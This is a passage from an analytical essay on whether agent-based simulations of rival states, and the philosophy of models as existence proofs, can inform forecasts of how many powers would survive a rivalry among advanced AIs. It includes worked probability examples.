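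A forecast can score well on average mostly because wars tend to continue. New wars are much harder to predict, and the end of a rivalry among advanced AIs would be harder still because it would have no precedent. Even so, ViEWS adds to its record every month, so its users can learn how far to trust it.

### The same story in economics

Agent-based models stayed marginal in economics too. *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day by an economist who has used them, gives several reasons. Economists already had formal models, so simulation offered them less than it offered anthropologists, who had few. Its advocates wrote about its promise more than they produced useful models, and they kept citing the same two or three examples.

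Bad papers were also easy to produce. A beginner can learn NetLogo, a popular program for building such models, in a week. In five years as an assistant professor, the economist received at least 100 agent-based modeling papers to review, and isn't sure that any of them were good. Many described their results at length but included almost nothing about the rules behind them. This is one referee's experience, and the economist admits that editors probably sent the best papers to more senior reviewers.

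The post's main explanation is that data became easy to get. By 2010 economists were more interested in measuring the effect of one thing on another than in new theories. A simulation usually produces a pattern over time, which is harder to check against data than a standard theory's prediction that, for example, a price will rise.

The explanation that better data pushed simulation aside fits research on civil wars well, because there are many civil wars to measure. It fits research on polarity much less well, because history contains only a handful of well-documented systems of great powers. If the explanation is right, data should have displaced simulation least in the study of polarity.

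A reader's comment on the post suggests that simulation works best in fields with many theories and little data, where it can quickly rule out theories that could never match the few facts available. There are also many theories about rivalry among advanced AIs, but there is even less data, so a simulation would have almost no facts with which to rule any of them out.

### Work that continues

A group at the Australian National University has continued to simulate states and has applied its model to cyberspace, a domain closer to AI. In the 2018 article *Modelling Hegemonic Power Transition in Cyberspace*, Brizhinev, Ryan and Bradbury had states meet in pairs and either attack or cooperate, with wealth and power deciding the result. Hegemons emerged, as they do in models of land and sea. How strongly they dominated depended on how much harder it becomes to gain power as wealth grows and on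 how much states cooperate.

Brizhinev and colleagues argue that cyberspace is less suited to hegemony than the physical domains, because power is more spread out there and cooperation is easier. Axelrod's sea-power variant suggests the opposite, since one actor tended to dominate. The modellers disagree because they made different assumptions about a world without distance. Axelrod changed only how far his actors could reach, while Brizhinev and colleagues also relied on the claim that states cooperate more easily in cyberspace. Anyone applying either model to AI would have to decide whether AIs cooperate more easily than states do, which can't be learned from the models.

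In the Australian simulation, power and lifespan varied continuously, and hegemons were the states at the top of the range rather than a separate kind of state. If real power varies in the same way, the number of great powers depends partly on where a researcher draws the line. For example, if the five strongest states have powers of 100, 80, 65, 50 and 40, a cut-off of 70% of the leader's power gives two great powers and a cut-off of 50% gives four.

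The group's work has also reached a wider public through *Modelling the Trump effect*, a commentary on the Australian strategic-policy site The Strategist. It uses the same model, tuned for the physical world, to interpret Donald Trump's "America First" agenda. In its two simulations, 20 states start out equal. With little cooperation, one long-lived hegemon dominates a few middle powers and many weak states. With more cooperation, every state is richer, but challengers replace the hegemon from time to time. The commentary compares the Bretton Woods agreement, which set up the postwar economic order, to a move from the first simulated world to the second. It argues that Trump may be moving the world back, which would leave all countries poorer but make American dominance last longer.

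The commentary acknowledges that such models show general classes of behaviour and don't make precise predictions, but its claims still go further than its evidence. It describes the model as "solid enough" to represent the postwar boom, but supports this only with a broad resemblance between a graph and history. The simulated states began equal, while the United States in 1945 was far ahead of every other country. The model's time steps don't correspond to years, so it can't show how much longer American dominance would last. There is also no measurement of how much one country's trade policy would change cooperation among the others. Readers of a newspaper or a policy site are unlikely to know how much these gaps matter.

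At George Mason University, Masad instead began with two established models associated with the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, both built to represent decisions in actual international crises. Masad's less rational states often settled for a good enough option rather than searching for the best, which the original model did not allow. He planned to add more statistical controls, compare the two models and extend the method to other models of international relations. That would be a cumulative research programme, in which researchers test each new model against older ones on the same data. *Agents, Networks And Empirical Data*, another George Mason dissertation, also extended a well-known model to study alliances. Two dissertations are a start, but such a programme needs other researchers to take up the same models.

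Li and Zhang (2026), in *A Linear Model of Geopolitics*, avoid simulation, objecting that the results of border simulations, including the one by Turchin's team, depend on the modeller's choice of map or algorithm. In their model the world is a line running from −1 to 1, and each place on it has a lord who decides which state to join. Large states have an advantage in trade, which is free within a state but costs more with distance outside it, while small states are cheaper to govern. Li and Zhang prove that the model has exactly one equilibrium, so the same settings always produce the same borders.

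Location matters a great deal in this world. A lord's consumption is 1/R, where R measures how remote a state is from everyone else:

R = exp(τ/2 × [(1 + L)² + (1 − M)²]).

Here L and M are the state's left and right borders, and τ is the cost of trading over distance. If τ is 1, a state from −0.25 to 0.25 has an R of about 1.76, and one of the same size from 0.25 to 0.75 has an R of about 2.25. Lords in the central state consume 28% more, so lords nearer the edge have a reason to join a state closer to the middle.

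On the five-state ring, by contrast, the outcome depended on the order of moves. Li and Zhang remove that uncertainty, but they also chose their map, a line, and their states form by consent rather than conquest. Their model can explain why states have the sizes they do when nobody can take land by force, but it can't show whether a world of competing conquerors ends in hegemony, which is the question that matters most for AI.

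### What a decline would prove

If simulation did decline in international relations, that is only weak evidence that simulations of state systems cannot improve forecasts. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident in that claim. A decline was very likely if the claim is true, say 90%, but also fairly likely if it is false, say 60%, because scholars had better data and career prospects elsewhere. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and the reader's confidence should rise to 60%. The parallel decline in economics adds little, because easily obtained data and the prestige of statistics probably affected both disciplines.

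The reasons simulation declined in international relations apply to AI to different degrees. The move towards causal measurement hardly applies, because statistics has no advantage over simulation when the rivalry hasn't happened and nobody can measure its effects. Researchers simulating AI rivals could avoid losing code and failing to build on earlier work by publishing their programs and testing them against previous ones.

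Simulation could also come back into fashion. Drezner, in *The Future of International Relations Theory?*, wonders whether a more complicated world will lead scholars to use AI as a theoretical aid, although he doubts his own suggestion. One of his readers proposed having AI agents play countries and checking the results against past events, much as Hua and colleagues did with the First World War. Neither simulation's past decline nor a revival brought on by language models would be evidence of whether it works.

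Models of rival AIs are even harder to test than models of rival states, because we could not really test a model of how many AI powers survive until the rivalry was over.

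## Reading the models as proofs of possibility

A model that nobody can test as a forecast may still be worth building to show that something is possible. Axelrod presented his tribute model as an existence proof that simple local rules can combine small political units into larger ones. Formal models of politics took the actors as given, and he wanted to know how new ones arise, as the United States did from thirteen colonies.

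By his definition, a new actor has emerged when a group controls its members, acts as one body towards outsiders, and is recognized by them. He then examined clusters, groups in which every actor is at least 50% committed to every other. Nobody in a cluster ever fought its strongest member, although the rules allowed several members to attack it together. Strong members protected weak ones, and members attacked and defended as a group. The evidence for recognition is weaker. Outsiders took a cluster's joint strength into account, but they could hardly do otherwise, because the rules give every actor full knowledge of everyone's wealth and commitments.

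Axelrod ended with questions for later work, such as what minimal conditions a new actor needs to emerge and what makes one collapse. He wrote that no one would believe the model's answers were necessarily accurate for the real world. He hoped instead for useful concepts, hypotheses that researchers could test on real data, and hints about where a small change in policy might prevent a war.

### The models people already use

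Epstein (2008), in the published lecture *Why Model?*, argues more broadly that anyone who imagines how a war or an epidemic would unfold is already using a model, and that people can only choose whether to write theirs down. An implicit model has hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. Epstein therefore asks critics who question whether he can validate his model if they can validate their own.

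Anyone who expects rival AIs to keep one another in check probably assumes that the rivals will notice a leader in time, that they can hurt it, and that none of them would rather let the others do the fighting. In a program, each of these assumptions is a line of code that another person can change. But writing a model down doesn't make it more likely to be right. Epstein's retort answers critics who trust a hunch, but not those who put little trust in either hunches or programs.

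Epstein lists sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. One is explanation, which he distinguishes sharply from prediction. Plate tectonics explains earthquakes, but nobody can use it to predict when and where the next one will strike. Simulations of states have weaker support than plate tectonics, because geologists have measured the movement of the plates, while nobody has measured the thresholds at which Cederman's states attack.

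Another reason on the list is to guide data collection. Physicists deduced radio waves from Maxwell's equations and only then looked for them. But those equations already summed up many experiments on electricity and magnetism, so even a surprising consequence was worth a search. A modeller who chose her rules for convenience has much less reason to expect a surprising consequence to turn out true.

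### What a single run can refute

An existence proof is most powerful against a claim that an outcome never happens under certain conditions, because a single run that meets the conditions and ends in the outcome refutes it. Thomas Schelling described this use when he presented his model of neighbourhoods. According to Sugden's *Credible Worlds* (2000), Schelling thought that simple demonstrations could discredit claims that begin "It stands to reason that". Such a claim may still be true, but reasoning alone has not established it.

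"Balancing always prevents hegemony" can be a claim about what follows from states' wish to survive, or about what real states do. A simulation can refute only the first. Testing the second requires historical evidence, and the ancient systems that Kaufman and colleagues studied already count heavily against it, because they repeatedly ended in hegemony.

We can refute the first version by hand with a small invented example. One state has a strength of 40 and four others have 15 each. The stronger side always wins, the winner gains half the loser's strength, and all four weaker states want to stop the leader. The leader attacks one of them.

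| Allies that arrive in time | Strength against the leader's 40 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | The leader wins and rises to 47.5 |
| One | 30 | The leader wins |
| Two | 45 | The coalition stops the leader |
| Three | 60 | The coalition stops the leader |

If no ally arrives in time, the three remaining states have a combined 45 and can no longer stop the leader, even if they all unite. This world can therefore end in hegemony even though every state in it is willing to balance.

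The example also shows that the original claim assumes a coalition forms faster than the leader can conquer. A safer claim would be "balancing prevents hegemony if enough allies arrive before the first conquest". This version suggests measuring how long allies take to respond compared with how long an attack takes. Historians could estimate this for past coalitions. For AI, researchers could run exercises and record how long companies or governments take to agree on a response to a rival's breakthrough.

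One run is also enough to disprove the claim that a strong defence always keeps many powers alive, and Cederman's simulations include such a run. His finding that defences made hegemony *more likely* concerns the direction of an effect, so it needs many runs. Suppose that 8 runs out of 20 end in hegemony with weak defences and 12 out of 20 with strong ones. If the true share were 50% in both cases, chance would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 13% of the time. If the counts were 80 and 120 out of 200, chance would almost never produce such a gap.

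A theorist can answer a refutation by narrowing the claim. Lazer questioned whether Cederman's finding applies to a world that already consists of great powers, and realists could use that doubt to narrow their own claim. They can say that strong defences keep several *great* powers alive once such powers exist. Simulations that began with hundreds of tiny states don't refute that claim, but a modeller could test its logic by starting with five large states.

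### From the model's world to the real one

Sugden asked why economists take unrealistic models seriously, using as examples Schelling's model and George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market. In Akerlof's market, only the owner knows how good a car is. At any price p, owners offer only the cars that are worth less than p to them, so the average car on sale is worth p/2 to its owner. Buyers value any car at one and a half times what its owner does, so the average car on sale is worth only 0.75p to them. Nobody buys at that price, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

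On a modest reading, Akerlof and Schelling showed only that a cause *could* have a particular effect. Sugden accepts that this kind of work, which he calls conceptual exploration, is valuable, but he thinks they were doing more. Akerlof wrote about insurance and about credit in poor countries, and Schelling about who sits with whom at a baseball training camp. They would not have needed these real cases if they had wanted only a counterexample.

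But neither man could deduce anything about the real world from his model. If we state every assumption as a condition (if people lived on a checkerboard, if they came in exactly two types, and so on), Schelling's result becomes a theorem that applies to no actual city. To say something about Chicago, he has to make an inductive leap from the model's world to ours. Sugden thinks the leap is more reasonable the more credible the model is as an account of what could have been true.

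He sets out the leap as an argument with two premises. Applied to rival AIs, it might run like this:

1. In the model, easy conquest causes hegemony.
2. Conquest among advanced AIs is easy.
3. So there is reason to expect hegemony among advanced AIs.

Running the simulation again supports only the first premise. The second needs evidence about AIs. Even if both are true, the conclusion could still be false, because the model may leave out something that changes the effect of easy conquest. Nuclear weapons are an obvious candidate, because a state that could conquer all its rivals in Cederman's world may be unable to do so where the last rival can destroy its cities.

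The leap from model to world would be safer if causes added up, as forces do in physics. The philosopher John Stuart Mill believed that social causes do. Sugden finds his argument inadequate, and the five-state ring shows how the idea can fail. Letting every state reach every other raises hegemony's share from 22% to 44%, and giving the winner none of the loser's wealth lowers it from 22% to zero. Making both changes together also gives zero, rather than the 22% we would get if the effects added up. This happens because the strong states eliminate D and then B, after which A, C and E are too evenly matched for any of them to attack.

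Philosophers still disagree about the inference from model worlds to the real one. Hoyningen-Huene (2018), in *Sugden on Economic Models*, calls this induction "putative" and focuses on the "significant similarity" between the two worlds on which Sugden bases it. Similarity is a difficult basis for reasoning from simulated states to AIs, because the two are alike in some ways (unequal strength, no certain protector) and very different in others (copying, territory). Julian Reiss raises a more general puzzle, the explanation paradox, in which three claims can't all be correct: economic models are false, they nevertheless explain, and only true accounts can explain. Sugden's *How fictional accounts can explain* rejects the third. His 2009 follow-up, *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, defends the idea of credible worlds while granting that many modellers see their own work as conceptual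 exploration.

### Possible explanations and actual ones

Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016) distinguish two kinds of toy model in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*. An embedded toy model belongs to a well-confirmed theory, as a very simple model of a planet's orbit belongs to Newton's mechanics, while an autonomous one has no such theory behind it. Embedded models can explain how something actually happens, but some important autonomous models are best read as showing only how it could possibly happen. Every simulation of a state system is autonomous, because there is no confirmed theory of world politics from which to derive its rules.

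The philosopher James Nguyen replied in 2020 that we can learn something true about actual things from such models. He argued that we should conclude from Schelling's model that a city whose residents have mild preferences is susceptible to segregation, not that those preferences caused Chicago's segregation. This is a claim about the real Chicago, and it can be true even if something else caused the segregation.

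That second part limits how useful Nguyen's reading is for forecasting. A glass in thick packaging is breakable even if it never breaks. Likewise, a world of rivals that can eliminate one another may be susceptible to hegemony and still keep several powers for centuries because of deterrence, law or luck. Physicists can calculate how much air resistance slows a falling feather because they know how it combines with gravity, but nobody knows how a susceptibility to hegemony combines with whatever works against it.

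Till Grüne-Yanoff argued in a 2009 paper that people can learn from a minimal economic model if it gives them reason to be less confident that something is impossible. His account fits existence proofs closely. On this account, how much a forecaster learns depends on what she believed before and why. Roberto Fumagalli rejected this kind of account in *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015).

Suppose a forecaster is 30% confident in a law that strong defences always prevent hegemony, and would otherwise put the chance of hegemony at 50%. In a world with strong defences, her forecast is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 50%, or 35%. Then she learns of Cederman's result. If she believed in the law only because it seemed to follow from reasoning, she should drop it, and her forecast rises to 50%. If historical cases also persuaded her, she might keep 15% confidence in the law, and her forecast rises to 42.5%.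 A forecaster who never believed in the law would stay at 50%. The proof can change a forecast only by removing a reason to believe the law, because it does not measure how often hegemony occurs.

### Too much freedom over the rules

A modeller who can change any rule can usually get any outcome. For example, the ring model always ends in hegemony if the richest state able to attack moves first, and never if the poorest does. So each side of the argument can cite a version of the model as proof that the outcome it predicts is possible.

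An existence proof can be evidence about the world only if it could have failed. A modeller who keeps adjusting her rules until several powers survive would probably succeed whether or not several powers could really last, so her success is no evidence that they can. Suppose instead that she takes her rules from observed behaviour and fixes them before the first run. If several powers would survive in her simulation 80% of the time when this is possible in the world, and 20% of the time when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 4. Seeing them survive should then raise a reader's confidence that several powers can last from 50% to 80%.

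Edmonds (2010), in *Bootstrapping Knowledge About Social Phenomena Using Simulation Models*, points out that any simulation of society contains many assumptions that evidence does not directly support. He also thinks hopes for quite general models of social phenomena are ill-founded, and a single model of "rivalry" meant to cover ancient empires, modern states and AI companies would be very general.

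For states, existence proofs about how many powers survive are also largely redundant, because history already provides them. China's unification under Qin shows that rivalry can end with one power, and the long division of modern Europe shows that it can last for centuries without one power winning. A simulation can add something by showing that an outcome is possible without a certain ingredient, for example that several powers can survive without alliances. History can't easily show this, because real states have nearly always had alliances. There is no such history for AIs, so a bare existence proof is worth more, but only to someone who had ruled the outcome out.

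Readers treat an analogy as an analysis, the mistake Pepinsky warned about, even when modellers try to prevent it. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book for the Club of Rome, used a computer model to illustrate how delayed feedback between population, industry and resources could lead to collapse. The book said that its graphs were not exact predictions, but many readers still took them as predictions and attacked the model for being wrong. Its writers were partly to blame, since they also called the model developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers.

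A defender of simulation can accept all of this and still argue that a model should have some influence on a forecast if there is some chance that its mechanism is the right one.

### Putting the model into a forecast

The influence can be calculated. Let p be the forecaster's probability for hegemony without the model, m the share of runs that end in hegemony, and w her probability that the model captures the right mechanism. If she returns to p when the model is wrong, her new forecast is

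w × m + (1 − w) × p.

Suppose p is 50% and the model ends in hegemony in 80% of its runs.

| Chance that the model captures the right mechanism | Calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% | 53% |
| 25% | 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 50% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% | 65% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

To move the forecast from 50% to 60%, she would have to give the model a one-in-three chance of being right. That probability, w, has to come from outside the model, for example from measurements of how real rivals behave. If the modeller picked the rules for convenience, w should be close to zero. Mechanisms that fit the same facts also have to share the probability. If five fit equally well, and there is a 50% chance that the right mechanism is one nobody has thought of, each of the five gets 10%.

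When w is small, the forecast depends mostly on the part of the formula that doesn't involve the simulation. In the first row, 45 of the 53 points come from what the forecaster believes if the model is wrong. If she thinks it would fail because it leaves out nuclear retaliation, she might put the chance of hegemony at only 30% in that case. Her forecast is then 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30%, or 35%, even though the model pointed strongly towards hegemony.

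The 80% is doubtful too, because a share depends on how the modeller spreads out the settings she tests. With w at 10% and p at 50%, the three shares from the invented model that switches at a threshold of 2 (11%, 30% and 56%) give forecasts of 46%, 48% and 51%. The same model can therefore move the forecast below or above 50%, depending on a choice of settings that has nothing to do with AI.

A reader can also accept a model's mechanism without accepting its numbers. Someone who accepted every rule of the five-state ring, but thought an attack threshold of 1.4 as likely as 1.5, would have to average 69% and 22% to get about 46%.

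A forecast about AI also needs a date, but nobody knows how many rounds of a simulation correspond to ten years of competition between AI developers. The number of rounds matters because Cederman's model of war sizes kept losing states long after it had settled into a rough balance. The share of runs that have ended in hegemony may therefore be low if the modeller stops early and high if she waits.

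### When agreement between models counts

One model with a small w barely changes a forecast, but several models together might change it more. A result that holds in many different models is less likely to come from an arbitrary detail of one of them.

Sugden takes this argument seriously but finds a gap in it. He experimented with Schelling's model at various settings, kept getting segregation, and felt fairly confident that a grid of triangles or hexagons would give the same result. He points out that all of this "remains in the world of models". It makes him confident about other model cities, but he needs a further inference to reach conclusions about real ones.

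In a 2014 paper on Schelling's model, Petri Ylikoski and Emrah Aydinonat argued that researchers should judge a whole family of related models rather than one alone. Comparing the models shows which assumptions a result needs. But models in a family tend to resemble one another. Schelling's result survived many kinds of changes, yet in 2006 Elizabeth Bruch and Robert Mare reported that it was sensitive to a feature many versions shared, a sharp threshold at which people become unhappy. Other researchers later disputed their finding, but nobody could have raised the issue by changing only the shape of the grid.

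How much shared features matter can be seen by multiplying likelihood ratios. Suppose that a model which has some connection with real rivalry would end mostly in hegemony with a chance of 80% if hegemony is coming, and of 50% if it isn't. The ratio is 1.6. A forecaster who starts at 50% and then sees several such models agree should end up here:

| Models that agree on hegemony | Errors unrelated | All results due to one shared rule |
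|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 80% | 62% |
| 10 | 99% | 62% |

The first column of results assumes that each model has some connection to the real world. If every modeller invented her numbers for convenience, each ratio is 1, and so is the product of all ten.

Models therefore count as independent to the extent that their likely mistakes differ. Writing them separately in different programming languages doesn't make them independent if their central rules are the same. Basing the rules on different evidence helps more. One model might take its attack rule from historical wars, another from the decisions of human players, and a third from measurements of how AI systems behave. Different theories could also add variety. Pepinsky wants modellers to build in the assumptions of rival theories of international relations, and to show that what they left out would make no difference. Agreement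 between a realist model and one built on a rival theory is harder to explain away than agreement between two realist models.

Some models that seem independent share the same limitation. The tabletop game Intelligence Rising and the simulation of four AI companies played by language models have different players, rules and designers, and both often ended without a single winner. But both also stopped too early to show whether several powers would last, so their agreement is little evidence that they would.

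The strongest apparent agreement among the simulations is that a single state survives, which happened in most runs by Johnson and colleagues and in Kuperman's baseline. But both models leave little room for new powers. No new state ever appears in Kuperman's model, and in Johnson's, provinces can break away only when a war has cut up an existing state.

Under a different rule, hegemony occurs but doesn't last. Suppose each power has a 5% chance of disappearing in any year, whatever the others do, and a new power appears on average once every ten years. In the long run, the number of powers averages 0.1 / 0.05 = 2, and there are fewer than two about 41% of the time. If a new power appears every four years instead, the average is 5, and there are fewer than two only about 4% of the time.

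This arithmetic is also an existence proof, and it rests on the unstated assumption that a hegemon can't keep newcomers out. If it can, the number of powers stays at one once it falls that low. For AI, the things to measure are how often new developers reach the frontier and how far a leader could stop them, for instance by buying up chips or persuading governments to license only a few companies.
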